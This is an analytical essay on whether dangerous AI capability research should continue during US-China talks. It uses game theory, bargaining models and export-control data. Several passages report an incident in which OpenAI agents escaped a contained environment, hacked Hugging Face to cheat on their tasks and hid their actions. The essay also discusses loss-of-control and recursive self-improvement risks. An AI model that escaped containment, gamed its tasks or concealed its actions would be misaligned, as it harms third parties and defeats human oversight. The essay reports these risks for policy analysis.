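# Should dangerous AI capability research continue while international agreements on it are negotiated?

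## What is the choice, and who faces it now?

Dangerous capability research is work that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems better at tasks that could lead to mass harm or loss of human control. The usual examples are offensive cyber operations, weapons design and automated AI research. During 2026 the United States and China began official talks about the risks of advanced AI, and the heads of several leading AI companies publicly called for slower development. Neither government has published a draft agreement that would limit the research, but the subject has come up in meetings between the two presidents. The practical question is what should happen to the research during the talks.

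AI research can advance much faster than treaty negotiations. Diplomats in Geneva set up a working group on a chemical weapons ban in 1980. They finished the text in 1992, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. AI developers release more capable models several times a year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in a September essay that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could take over the internet in six to twelve months unless researchers slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). He may well be wrong, but even five times his estimate is at most five years, less than half the time diplomats took to agree on the chemical weapons text.

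The interim period is the time between the first talks on an agreement and the day its limits become binding. Making no decision about the research during that period in effect allows it to continue as fast as money and chips permit.

### Which research the dispute is about

People who argue about "dangerous AI research" often have different activities in mind. Building a capability means training or equipping a model to do something harmful better than existing models can, such as finding unknown software flaws and using them to break in. Testing means measuring whether a model has that ability. Defensive work means using AI or other tools to reduce the harm, for example by fixing software flaws before an attacker finds them. Safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems following their instructions and to detect when they don't.

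The dispute is about building dangerous capabilities. A halt could leave testing, defence and safety research free to continue, though these are not always easy to separate from building. A model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. To learn the most a model can do, testers have to draw out its best performance, which is a little like building. Tests can also do damage. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment in the summer of 2026 to cheat on their assigned tasks. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and hid what they were doing.

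A workable rule is to count work as building if it produces a system with more harmful ability than any earlier one, whatever the work's purpose. Some defensive and safety projects would then count as building, and an agreement would need exceptions for them.

Automated AI research is the hardest case. Its extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with people doing less and less of the work. Martin worries that people cannot impose their will on models more capable than their designers. Yet this research involves no single hazardous skill that a rule could identify. The experiments that lead to it also improve ordinary commercial products, so halting them costs a company far more than a ban on training models to design pathogens, for example.

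### The options and the stages

Five courses are open to a government or a company during the interim period.

- Full speed: it builds whatever it can until a binding agreement forbids it.
- Pacing: it slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, for example by spacing out large training runs or by waiting for safety tests before the next one.
- A mutual halt: all the main parties stop together on a date they have agreed.
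- A unilateral halt: one party stops and hopes that others will follow, or judges the work too dangerous to continue in any case.
- A conditional halt: one party offers to stop if its rival does, and to stay stopped for as long as the rival does.

Any of the halts is a moratorium if the parties declare it and set a time limit or a condition for ending it. The conditional halt, which resembles a compromise between the mutual and unilateral kinds, also requires that the party offering it be able to see whether the rival has stopped. Pacing has support inside the industry because of what Martin calls "collective fatalism". Many developers believe that somebody will eventually invent any technology that is possible, so an indefinite pause looks impractical to them. Pacing is meant to slow development enough for safeguards to catch up.

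How long any of these arrangements must last depends on how far diplomacy has progressed. In a dialogue, officials exchange views and may set up a means of contact, but they are not working on a text. In a negotiation, they have instructions to agree on wording. Governments then sign the text, and each state ratifies it by giving its formal consent. For the United States to ratify a treaty, two thirds of the senators present must vote for it. The obligations become binding only when the agreement enters into force, which for the Chemical Weapons Convention was 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification.

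International law does little to restrain states while they negotiate a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose while ratification is pending. No comparable duty applies before signature, so restraint during that period has to come from a separate promise. Two leaders can make such a promise quickly, by declaring a mutual halt in a joint statement without asking a parliament, but they can also drop it as quickly.

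### Two situations that look alike

Whether a party should halt depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has two standard rankings that fit this case. In the table, A and B each choose to continue or halt. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| What A and B do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
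|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A continues, B halts | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| A halts, B continues | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both continue | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, whatever B does, A does better by continuing. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B halts, and 2 instead of 1 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had halted. Promises alone do not help, because each party gains by breaking its promise. For both to halt, something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating that outweighs the gain, or the prospect of retaliation in later rounds.

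In the assurance game, each party likes it best when both halt, even compared with continuing alone. If A is sure that B will halt, A halts too, scoring 4 rather than 3. If A expects B to continue, A continues, scoring 2 rather than 1. Both halting and both continuing are stable outcomes, and which one the parties reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

Suppose the numbers measure how much A values each outcome, not just how A ranks them, and let *p* be the chance that B halts. Halting gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and continuing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so halting is better when *p* is above one half. If being the only one to stop is a disaster, worth −7 instead of 1, A must be more than 90 percent sure that B will halt before halting is the better choice. Two parties that both want to halt can therefore keep racing because each fears being the only one to stop.

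The two games differ only in whether a party would rather lead alone or have everyone stop. A government that mainly fears its rival's weapons will want to lead alone. One that mainly fears losing control of AI systems gains much less from leading, because the accident may well start in its own laboratories. So people who disagree about how dangerous the technology is are partly disagreeing about which game the parties are in.

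Martin describes the American companies as caught in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Strictly, that description fits an assurance game better, because a company in a true prisoner's dilemma would not slow down even with that assurance. But he also gives a reason to think the companies may face a true prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and a company that slows down while its competitor does not may lose value in the market.

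### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The companies operate under governments, and the two governments with the most advanced AI industries have so far only started a dialogue. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials had just held a first AI dialogue when Chinese President Xi Jinping came to Washington for a state visit on 23 September 2026. After the visit, the White House announced in a fact sheet that the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. ("Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI.) According to the fact sheet's text in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the next exchange would take place by November, and the two sides would also set up a bilateral channel to communicate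 about incidents.

The Chinese version matches it. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the state news agency's list of results from the visit, puts the AI dialogue and the incident channel together as its seventh item. The AI passages in both documents cover an exchange of views and a line of contact, but contain no promise to limit, slow or inspect any research.

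In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Reporting a runaway system through the channel after the fact can limit the damage, but it gives neither side any information about what the other is building in the interim.

On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave some details of the plan in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the two countries would go on competing and should "harbor no illusions"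 about their differences. The cooperation he described covered testing, control and warning, but did not extend to building AI. In the days before the next summit, the US broadcaster VOA pointed out that he had not said whether the incident channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) called a relationship "of strategic stability". Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The Chinese government's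 account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The US government had not yet issued its own account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks include this understanding.

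The next day, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This spoken statement was the closest thing to a promise about limits. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American public radio network NPR, noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. They might include a common testing standard, which would be compatible with developing AI at full speed, or a ceiling on the size of training runs, which would slow development.

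The newest step is domestic. On 3 December, Trump administration officials met Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, which had signed a pledge in September to strengthen internal oversight of their models. The companies committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to publish, by the same date, a timetable for technical controls meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes these terms from a White House statement. The terms govern how carefully the companies work but do not limit how fast.

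Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. As of early December, neither government had publicly committed to slow or halt dangerous capability research, or announced a date for negotiations on such a commitment. On the scale above, they are at the dialogue stage. If the "joint guardrails" become a subject of negotiation, the interim period may turn out to have begun on 20 November.

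### What each government says about slowing down

Trump's stated position is that the United States should not slow down. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, he played down calls for government action and said "whoever wins AI, wins", the Los Angeles Times reported. At the Washington summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In remarks that VOA reported after Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, but added that "we have to be careful".

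His remark about winning fits the prisoner's dilemma, with leading alone as the best outcome. But in explaining the joint guardrails on 20 November, he said, "Problem is, it may be too super." If he means that, he has begun to rank the outcomes differently. There is reason to doubt that he does, because at the same press conference, KJZZ reported, he promised to keep pushing for new data centres in the United States and announced penalties for companies that try to build them abroad. Other American politicians disagree with him outright. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has called for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban superintelligence.

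China's position is less clear. When a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about calls by Amodei, Elon Musk and others to slow AI, spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that all parties should promote open and inclusive development of AI for good, and that threat narratives and malicious competition would only disrupt global governance. His answer, as reported in Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, neither accepts nor refuses a slowdown. Xi speaks more readily than Trump about risk. He urged safeguards in Washington, and CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasted his measured tone with Trump's dismissal of the dangers. But "human control" is a standard for how AI systems behave, so a government can endorse it and still build at full speed if it believes its own systems meet it.

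Beijing objects to the terms of the American proposals. Amodei had called for a slowdown while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and a Global Times editorial dismissed the package as a "Cold War playbook". From China's perspective, a halt on those terms could preserve an American lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened the restrictions with new rules on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

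Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing was bound to ask what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help on the safety of the most advanced systems while restricting its access to the computing power behind them. Some of the same American officials have so far been involved in pursuing both aims. Bessent, who presented the plans for the dialogue, runs one of the departments that helped draft the latest curbs, according to The Straits Times.

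## Does continuing the research strengthen a state's hand in negotiations?

The usual case for continuing the research during talks is that a strong country gets better terms than a weak one. This case combines four arguments. The first is that the research might serve as a bargaining chip, which a state pursues at least partly so that it can give it up in exchange for a concession. The second is that the research improves what the state gets if the talks fail. The third is that it might show resolve, by convincing the rival that the state won't give in under pressure. The fourth is that it might give the rival a reason to negotiate at all. These arguments depend on different facts, so a government can be right about one and wrong about the rest.

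### Trading the research away

A bargaining chip is useful only if its owner can give it up, the other side wants it gone, and the other side can't protect itself by building its own. A missile is easy to give up because soldiers can cut it up while inspectors watch. AI research is harder to give up because engineers can't unlearn a training method, and anyone who has copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can keep the copy. In the United States, private companies also own the research and earn money from the same models, so the president would need legal powers or the companies' consent to stop it.

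A government can offer to give up future work. The United States, for example, could promise that no American company will train a model above a certain size. The value of that promise depends mostly on what the country could do next, and so on its chips, engineers and money. A country that stops research for six months but keeps its data centres can still offer to give up its next training run. Continuing makes the offer more valuable only if it makes that next step more alarming or more believable. There is also a danger, familiar from Cold War arms talks, that a government will become attached to a programme it meant to trade away.

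Chinese officials seem to fear what a rival could do with AI. In September Chen Yixin, a top security official, warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten political security and critical information infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). But Beijing could want the American programme ended and still refuse to give up its own in exchange. After the Washington summit, The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* argued that the two governments can bargain over tariffs and rare earths but not over AI capability, because both think it determines their relative power. If that is right, the bargaining-chip argument fails for AI capability in general. It might still work for a narrow capability that both sides fear more than they benefit from, such as automated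 tools for attacking power grids.

China may also be able to match the research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. China has little reason to make large concessions for the removal of an American capability that it expects to match within a year, and American research helps it do so.

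### What each side gets without a deal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two rational parties would divide the gains from an agreement. They choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains, each measured from what that party would get without a deal. When they are dividing a fixed total, each gets its no-deal amount plus half of what remains after both no-deal amounts are subtracted from the total.

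Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total, and that without one A would get 30 and B would get 10. If they split the remaining 60 equally, A gets 30 + 30 = 60 and B gets 10 + 30 = 40. Now suppose A continues its research, which raises its no-deal outcome to 40 and lowers B's to 5. They have 55 left to split, so A gets 40 + 27.5 = 67.5 and B gets 32.5. In general, A's share is 50 + (*a* − *b*)/2, where *a* and *b* are the no-deal outcomes of A and B. A gains half a point for every point it adds to its own no-deal outcome or takes off B's.

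The research may also cause a catastrophe before anyone signs. Let *r* be the chance of that, and assume that the catastrophe is worth zero to A and that a halt would carry no such risk. Continuing then gives A an average of 67.5(1 − *r*), compared with a certain 60 from halting. A does better to stop and accept the worse terms if *r* is above 7.5/67.5, or about 11 percent. Over a five-year negotiation, that is about 2.3 percent a year, and over the twelve years that diplomats took to agree on the chemical weapons text, about 1 percent a year.

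B can respond by doing the same research. The last column of the table assumes a 5 percent risk of catastrophe whenever A continues.

| Situation | No-deal outcomes (A, B) | Shares in a deal (A, B) | A's average after the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halts, and B does not advance | 30, 10 | 60, 40 | 60 |
| A continues, and B falls behind | 40, 5 | 67.5, 32.5 | 64.1 |
| A continues, and B matches it | 30, 10 | 60, 40 | 57 |

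If B matches the research and restores the old no-deal outcomes, A's share returns to 60 and its research has added only risk. B is also worse off, averaging 38 instead of 40, and its own programme probably adds a further risk that isn't in the table.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. The highest risk A can tolerate equals its gain divided by its new share, so if the research raised A's share only from 60 to 62, the limit would be about 3 percent. The limit also falls if a catastrophe is worse for A than getting nothing. If A values it at −100, the limit drops from 11 percent to about 4.5 percent.

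The example understates A's reason to continue because it assumes that B makes no progress while A halts. If B used the time to catch up, the no-deal outcomes would be 25 for A and 20 for B, and halting would leave A with 52.5. Continuing just to keep its share at 60 would then be worth a risk of up to 12.5 percent to A, leaving aside any risk from B's own programme. This reason to continue is defensive, and its strength depends on how much a country would lose by stopping alone.

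Nash's rule also gives the threat to walk away more weight than some other models do. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the parties take turns making offers, and each loses something by delay. Two equally patient parties split the total about evenly. The threat to walk away matters only if walking away is worth more than staying. A would get 40 by walking away and 50 by staying, so B can ignore the threat. The split depends instead on how well each side does while the talks continue. A country whose companies earn money from new models in the meantime can wait more easily, so research may help it even if nobody believes it would leave the talks.

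A state's no-deal outcome can also improve so much that no agreement is possible. If A's rises to 92 while B's stays at 10, they add up to more than the 100 available, so no agreement can satisfy both parties. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and someone who believes this and expects to win has little reason to want a deal.

### Showing resolve

A show of resolve is persuasive only if a less determined government would be unwilling to make it. Continuing AI research is a weak signal by that standard, because companies do it for profit and the US government allows it whether or not talks are under way. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that there cannot be a moratorium without losing the competitive edge to China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). After a statement like that, Beijing learns nothing new about American resolve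 from another model release.

A negotiator who wants a halt has to convince the rival that the research will continue without a deal and stop with one. Johnson's remark makes the threat to continue more credible but the promise to stop less so. The Chinese experts Qi quoted in the state-run Global Times concluded that American calls to slow down and American refusals to stop both aim to contain China. If Beijing believes that, it has no reason to expect anything in return for a concession.

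Export controls on chips are a better signal of resolve, since they cost American companies sales and invite retaliation. But Washington has not always held firm. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports that Trump backed down in 2025 after China retaliated in the trade war. It describes the new chip rule of November 2026 as an attempt to tighten controls without antagonising China too much before the Shenzhen summit.

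### Giving the rival a reason to negotiate

In the Nash example, B already wants a deal because 40 is much better than 10. A rival that thinks it is catching up may not want one. Suppose A will accept no less than 60, which leaves at most 40 for B. If B believes it would get 45 without a deal, it will refuse. But if A's progress persuades B that it would get only 35, an agreement becomes possible.

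In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should first gain a lead so clear that China knew it could not win, and only then offer terms. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in its affairs. His plan offers no protection in the interim, because the most dangerous research has to succeed before the bargaining starts.

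Mark Beall, a former director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon, made a more modest case in May 2026, as Trump met Xi in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he took what he heard in meetings in China with Communist Party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and security strategists as proof that American pressure was working. All of them, he wrote, brought up American policies by name, including Pax Silica (an American-led partnership on chip supply chains), the Genesis Mission (a federal programme for using AI in science) and a White House directive against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Each time, they complained first about export controls, then about limits on remote access to computing power, and then about the listing of Chinese firms for trade restrictions. After that, they asked to move the conversation from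 competition to managing risk.

The deal he wants, which he calls a "competition floor", would not slow American research. Under the deal, the United States "accelerates as hard as it can" and tightens its export controls, while the two governments coordinate on the weaponisation of AI and on runaway systems. They would start with one sentence in a joint statement and an official on each side with the authority to work on the details.

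Beall's evidence is more about chips than research. All three complaints he lists concern access to hardware or markets. He mentions Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find unpatched flaws in every major operating system and that the company gave to a limited group in April, but he offers it as a reason for urgency and does not report that his hosts raised it. The complaints also show only that the controls hurt, and people who want them lifted have good reason to complain to a visiting American. When Beall brought up nuclear coordination between the United States and the Soviet Union, one of his counterparts replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union", and seems to have been thinking about where such deals lead.

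It is hard to accept Beall's claim that the first American-Chinese dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing "because there was no leverage". The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Six months after Geneva, while Joe Biden was still president, he and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

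Events since May fit his prediction better. The September summit produced an incident channel and a continuing dialogue, close to what he had asked for, and The Business Times noted that chip controls were not on the agenda. The pressure did not prevent this small agreement, but it is harder to tell whether it caused it, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime and both governments wanted to extend their trade truce.

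A country that thinks it is losing may also fight instead of negotiating. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game about a race to artificial superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. War games are weak evidence about real governments because they reflect what the players found plausible. Still, anyone who follows Aschenbrenner's plan has to explain why China would negotiate in the months when an attack could still change the result.

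### Leverage from chips and trade

If chips provide most of the pressure, a state may be able to gain leverage without the dangerous research. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described such an approach, a "strategy of leverage" that would use American AI exports to extract geopolitical and technological concessions. It said the strategy's supporters included promoters of international AI safety standards.

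A threat to cut off supplies lowers B's no-deal outcome without adding any risk of an accident in A's laboratories. If the threat lowers B's no-deal outcome from 10 to 5 and leaves A's at 30, A's share rises from 60 to 62.5. Successful research would raise it to 67.5, but the threat is the better choice if the research carries more than about a 7 percent risk of an accident.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed a bargain of this kind in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in Lawfare in October 2026 in response to calls by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for slower development. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States should aim for a deal that slows both countries and be prepared to threaten throttling to get it. Unlike an embargo, throttling lets the government tighten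 or loosen the flow by degrees, so it can reward a rival's restraint as well as punish its refusal.

China has good reasons to refuse an agreement that keeps it in second place. It seems to be narrowing the gap in advanced models and is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. A ceiling agreed now would limit China just as those advantages began to matter. Amodei's version of pacing makes the problem worse, because he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

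Computing power is the obvious thing to restrict. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two scenarios. In one, Chinese companies can rent American chips through American cloud providers. In the other, the United States enforces limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. The paper estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in 2027, from 6 times the Chinese total to 12 times. The result for 2030 depends heavily on how fast China expands its own chip production.

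| China's own chip production | US advantage in 2030, looser controls | US advantage in 2030, strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows fast | 3 times | 5 times |

The United States can threaten to widen the gap from fivefold to seventeenfold if Chinese production grows slowly, but only from threefold to fivefold if it grows fast. This leverage is therefore greatest in the next year or two and may largely disappear by the end of the decade, possibly before slow talks conclude.

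William Norris, an expert on economic security at Texas A&M University, has set out three conditions for this sort of economic pressure to succeed. The target must need the goods more than the sender needs the trade, it must have no other supplier at a similar price, and the sender's demand must be small enough for the target to accept. In an essay for China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), Charlie Andrade, an undergraduate at the University of Kansas, found that American tariffs and export controls on China over the past decade met none of these conditions. A threat to throttle computing power comes somewhat closer, though it has trouble with all three.

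Retaliation can cancel out what a state gains from a threat. China controls about 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earths, which American companies need for missiles and drones, and it restricted exports of them in 2025. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that the American AI boom also relies on many data centre components from China. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that, during the week of the Shenzhen summit, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest chip rules, and that China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. In the Nash example, if retaliation lowers A's no-deal outcome from 30 to 25, A's share falls back to 60 and A gains nothing from the threat.

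In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, the political scientist McFaul argues that the asymmetry in economic dependence favours Washington, because the United States depends less on the Chinese economy than China depends on the global economy. But Washington would need many other governments to join in to use China's dependence on world trade as leverage, and McFaul expects developing countries to refuse to split into two economic blocs.

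Threatening to withhold chips gives a state leverage only if the other side cannot easily do without them. Washington comes closest to meeting this condition, because China currently has no equal substitute for the most advanced chips. Chinese firms smuggle the best American chips and rent them in South-East Asia, which they would hardly do if domestic chips were good enough. Yet in December 2025 the Trump administration offered China chips that, according to The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025), it "doesn't even want". ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China's internet regulator had already told companies not to buy Nvidia chips. This makes a threat to withhold them look empty, but Beijing seems to be accepting a disadvantage now to escape the pressure later, and each new threat gives it another reason to become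 self-reliant.

Companies also get around the controls by going through other countries. Andrade notes that China's share of American imports fell between 2017 and 2024 while total imports kept rising, because firms moved their sourcing to Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Overseas data centres have provided a similar route for chips. The November rule is meant to close that route, and adds licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

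The proportionality condition supports Goldstein and Salib's main claim. Economic pain will not make a government give up an interest it considers existential, and Andrade argues that the United States, through its export controls, in effect asked China to accept American dominance indefinitely. Asking both countries to slow down together is a much smaller demand, though it may still be too large given how both governments see AI. Andrade would use the shared danger, rather than pressure, to win cooperation, and he proposes only a warning channel, common tests and a few red lines.

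Even a successful threat may only get China to sign an agreement, not comply with it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that opposes AI arms control, says that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to block enforcement. Throttling would partly address this problem, because Washington could reduce the flow again if it caught China cheating, whereas it could not take back a one-time concession.

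The threat also works only if Washington is willing to loosen the controls once China agrees, and so far it has used them for other purposes. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). The deal did not require any restraint in AI from China. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Washington might let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, after newer chips have overtaken them (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). He attached no condition about Chinese research, and offering those chips in a negotiation gives Washington little leverage if China will get them anyway.

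Congress may soon limit the president's power to relax export controls on China. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and GZERO Media expects further controls in the annual defence bill. If lawmakers write them into statute without a presidential waiver, the president will not be able to offer Beijing relief on his own authority.

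## How can continuing the research damage the negotiations?

Research that strengthens one side's bargaining position can also make an agreement harder to reach, or less useful once signed. The research may change the subject of the talks before they end, and the new knowledge may spread to people the agreement doesn't bind. The programme may gain defenders at home, and the rival may take it as a sign of bad faith. The research may also cause an accident before anyone signs.

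### The subject changes before the talks end

The United States and the Soviet Union took about 30 months to negotiate SALT I, their first agreements limiting strategic nuclear weapons. AI systems could change a great deal in that time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by task horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 Anthropic used METR's figures to argue that the world needs the option of a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that, in those figures, the horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in later models. That is a 180-fold increase in less than 30 months.

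If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(30/*d*) during a 30-month negotiation.

| Doubling time | Growth over 30 months | What a 12-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 20 times | six working weeks |
| 4 months | about 180 times | just over a working year |
| 89 days | about 1,200 times | about seven working years |

The seven-month figure is METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, and the newest measurements are closer to four months. The UK AI Security Institute reported 4.2 months in May 2026, using a stricter version of the measure that requires 80 percent success, and Anthropic gave about four months in June. The 89-day figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and covers models released since 2024. METR lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent in March, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its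 current tasks. The last column therefore extrapolates far beyond anything METR has measured, and the trend may well slow down.

Even at the slowest rate in the table, developers could pass a fixed limit while it is still being negotiated. Suppose the negotiators first propose banning models whose task horizon is more than eight times today's. Developers would pass that limit after 21 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and after 12 months if it doubles every four. The negotiators would then have to raise the limit or ask companies to withdraw models that customers already use. A limit high enough that developers would not pass it during the talks would allow almost everything that worried the two governments at the start.

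Diplomats have dealt with changing technology before by avoiding fixed lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals based on their intended use, so it covers poisons that nobody had invented in 1992. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer lets its members tighten limits on listed substances without new ratification. An AI agreement could use both methods, and could also limit computing power, which is easier to measure than an AI system's abilities.

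This would help most with narrow capabilities, such as models trained to design pathogens. It would help less with automated AI research, because the same experiments also serve harmless purposes. A limit on computing power also weakens over time because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI*, better algorithms and chips let developers do more with the same data centre. These improvements would continue even during a halt on large training runs, though probably more slowly.

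### Knowledge spreads and cannot be returned

Engineers can't unlearn what they discover during the talks, so each discovery adds to what the agreement has to control. It may also spread beyond the country that funded it.

Some of the research spreads through publication, including the release of models that anyone can download. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI warned that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable capabilities. Competitors also imitate one another, for example by training on the outputs of a stronger model. The research can also be stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where level five means protection against a determined attack by a leading state. They thought the companies were very unlikely to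 reach level four or five with quick fixes over a few months.

Two governments may be able to agree that neither will build a particular tool. Once companies in a dozen countries have it, all those countries need to join the agreement, and they have to control the use of something that already exists. The Fudan researchers think a global pause is already impossible to apply fully because thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups work on AI.

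Knowledge is of little use without chips. A start-up that reads a paper about a giant training run still can't afford the run. A lack of chips can therefore keep rivals from building the next generation of models, but it does much less to keep them from using finished ones, since running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training it did. People also argue that somebody else will make the discovery anyway, and with China only months behind, an American halt might indeed delay a discovery by less than a year. But this is a reason to want China to halt as well, and it doesn't support the idea that American research creates a lasting advantage.

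Research on keeping AI under control can continue, and even be published, without making the talks harder, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues for sharing these control methods, using the example of the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon.

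### The programme gains defenders

After another 30 months, a successful research programme will have more investors, customers and military users than it has now, and they may oppose a treaty that restricts it. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to put their AI on classified networks. On 1 June Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, a week after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. People who invest at that price expect better models. If all 100 US senators vote on a treaty, opponents need to persuade only 34 of them to block it.

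Rendall and colleagues think these interests already affect how Americans see China. They argue that the technology industry does much of the lobbying behind the idea of an AI race, and they compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

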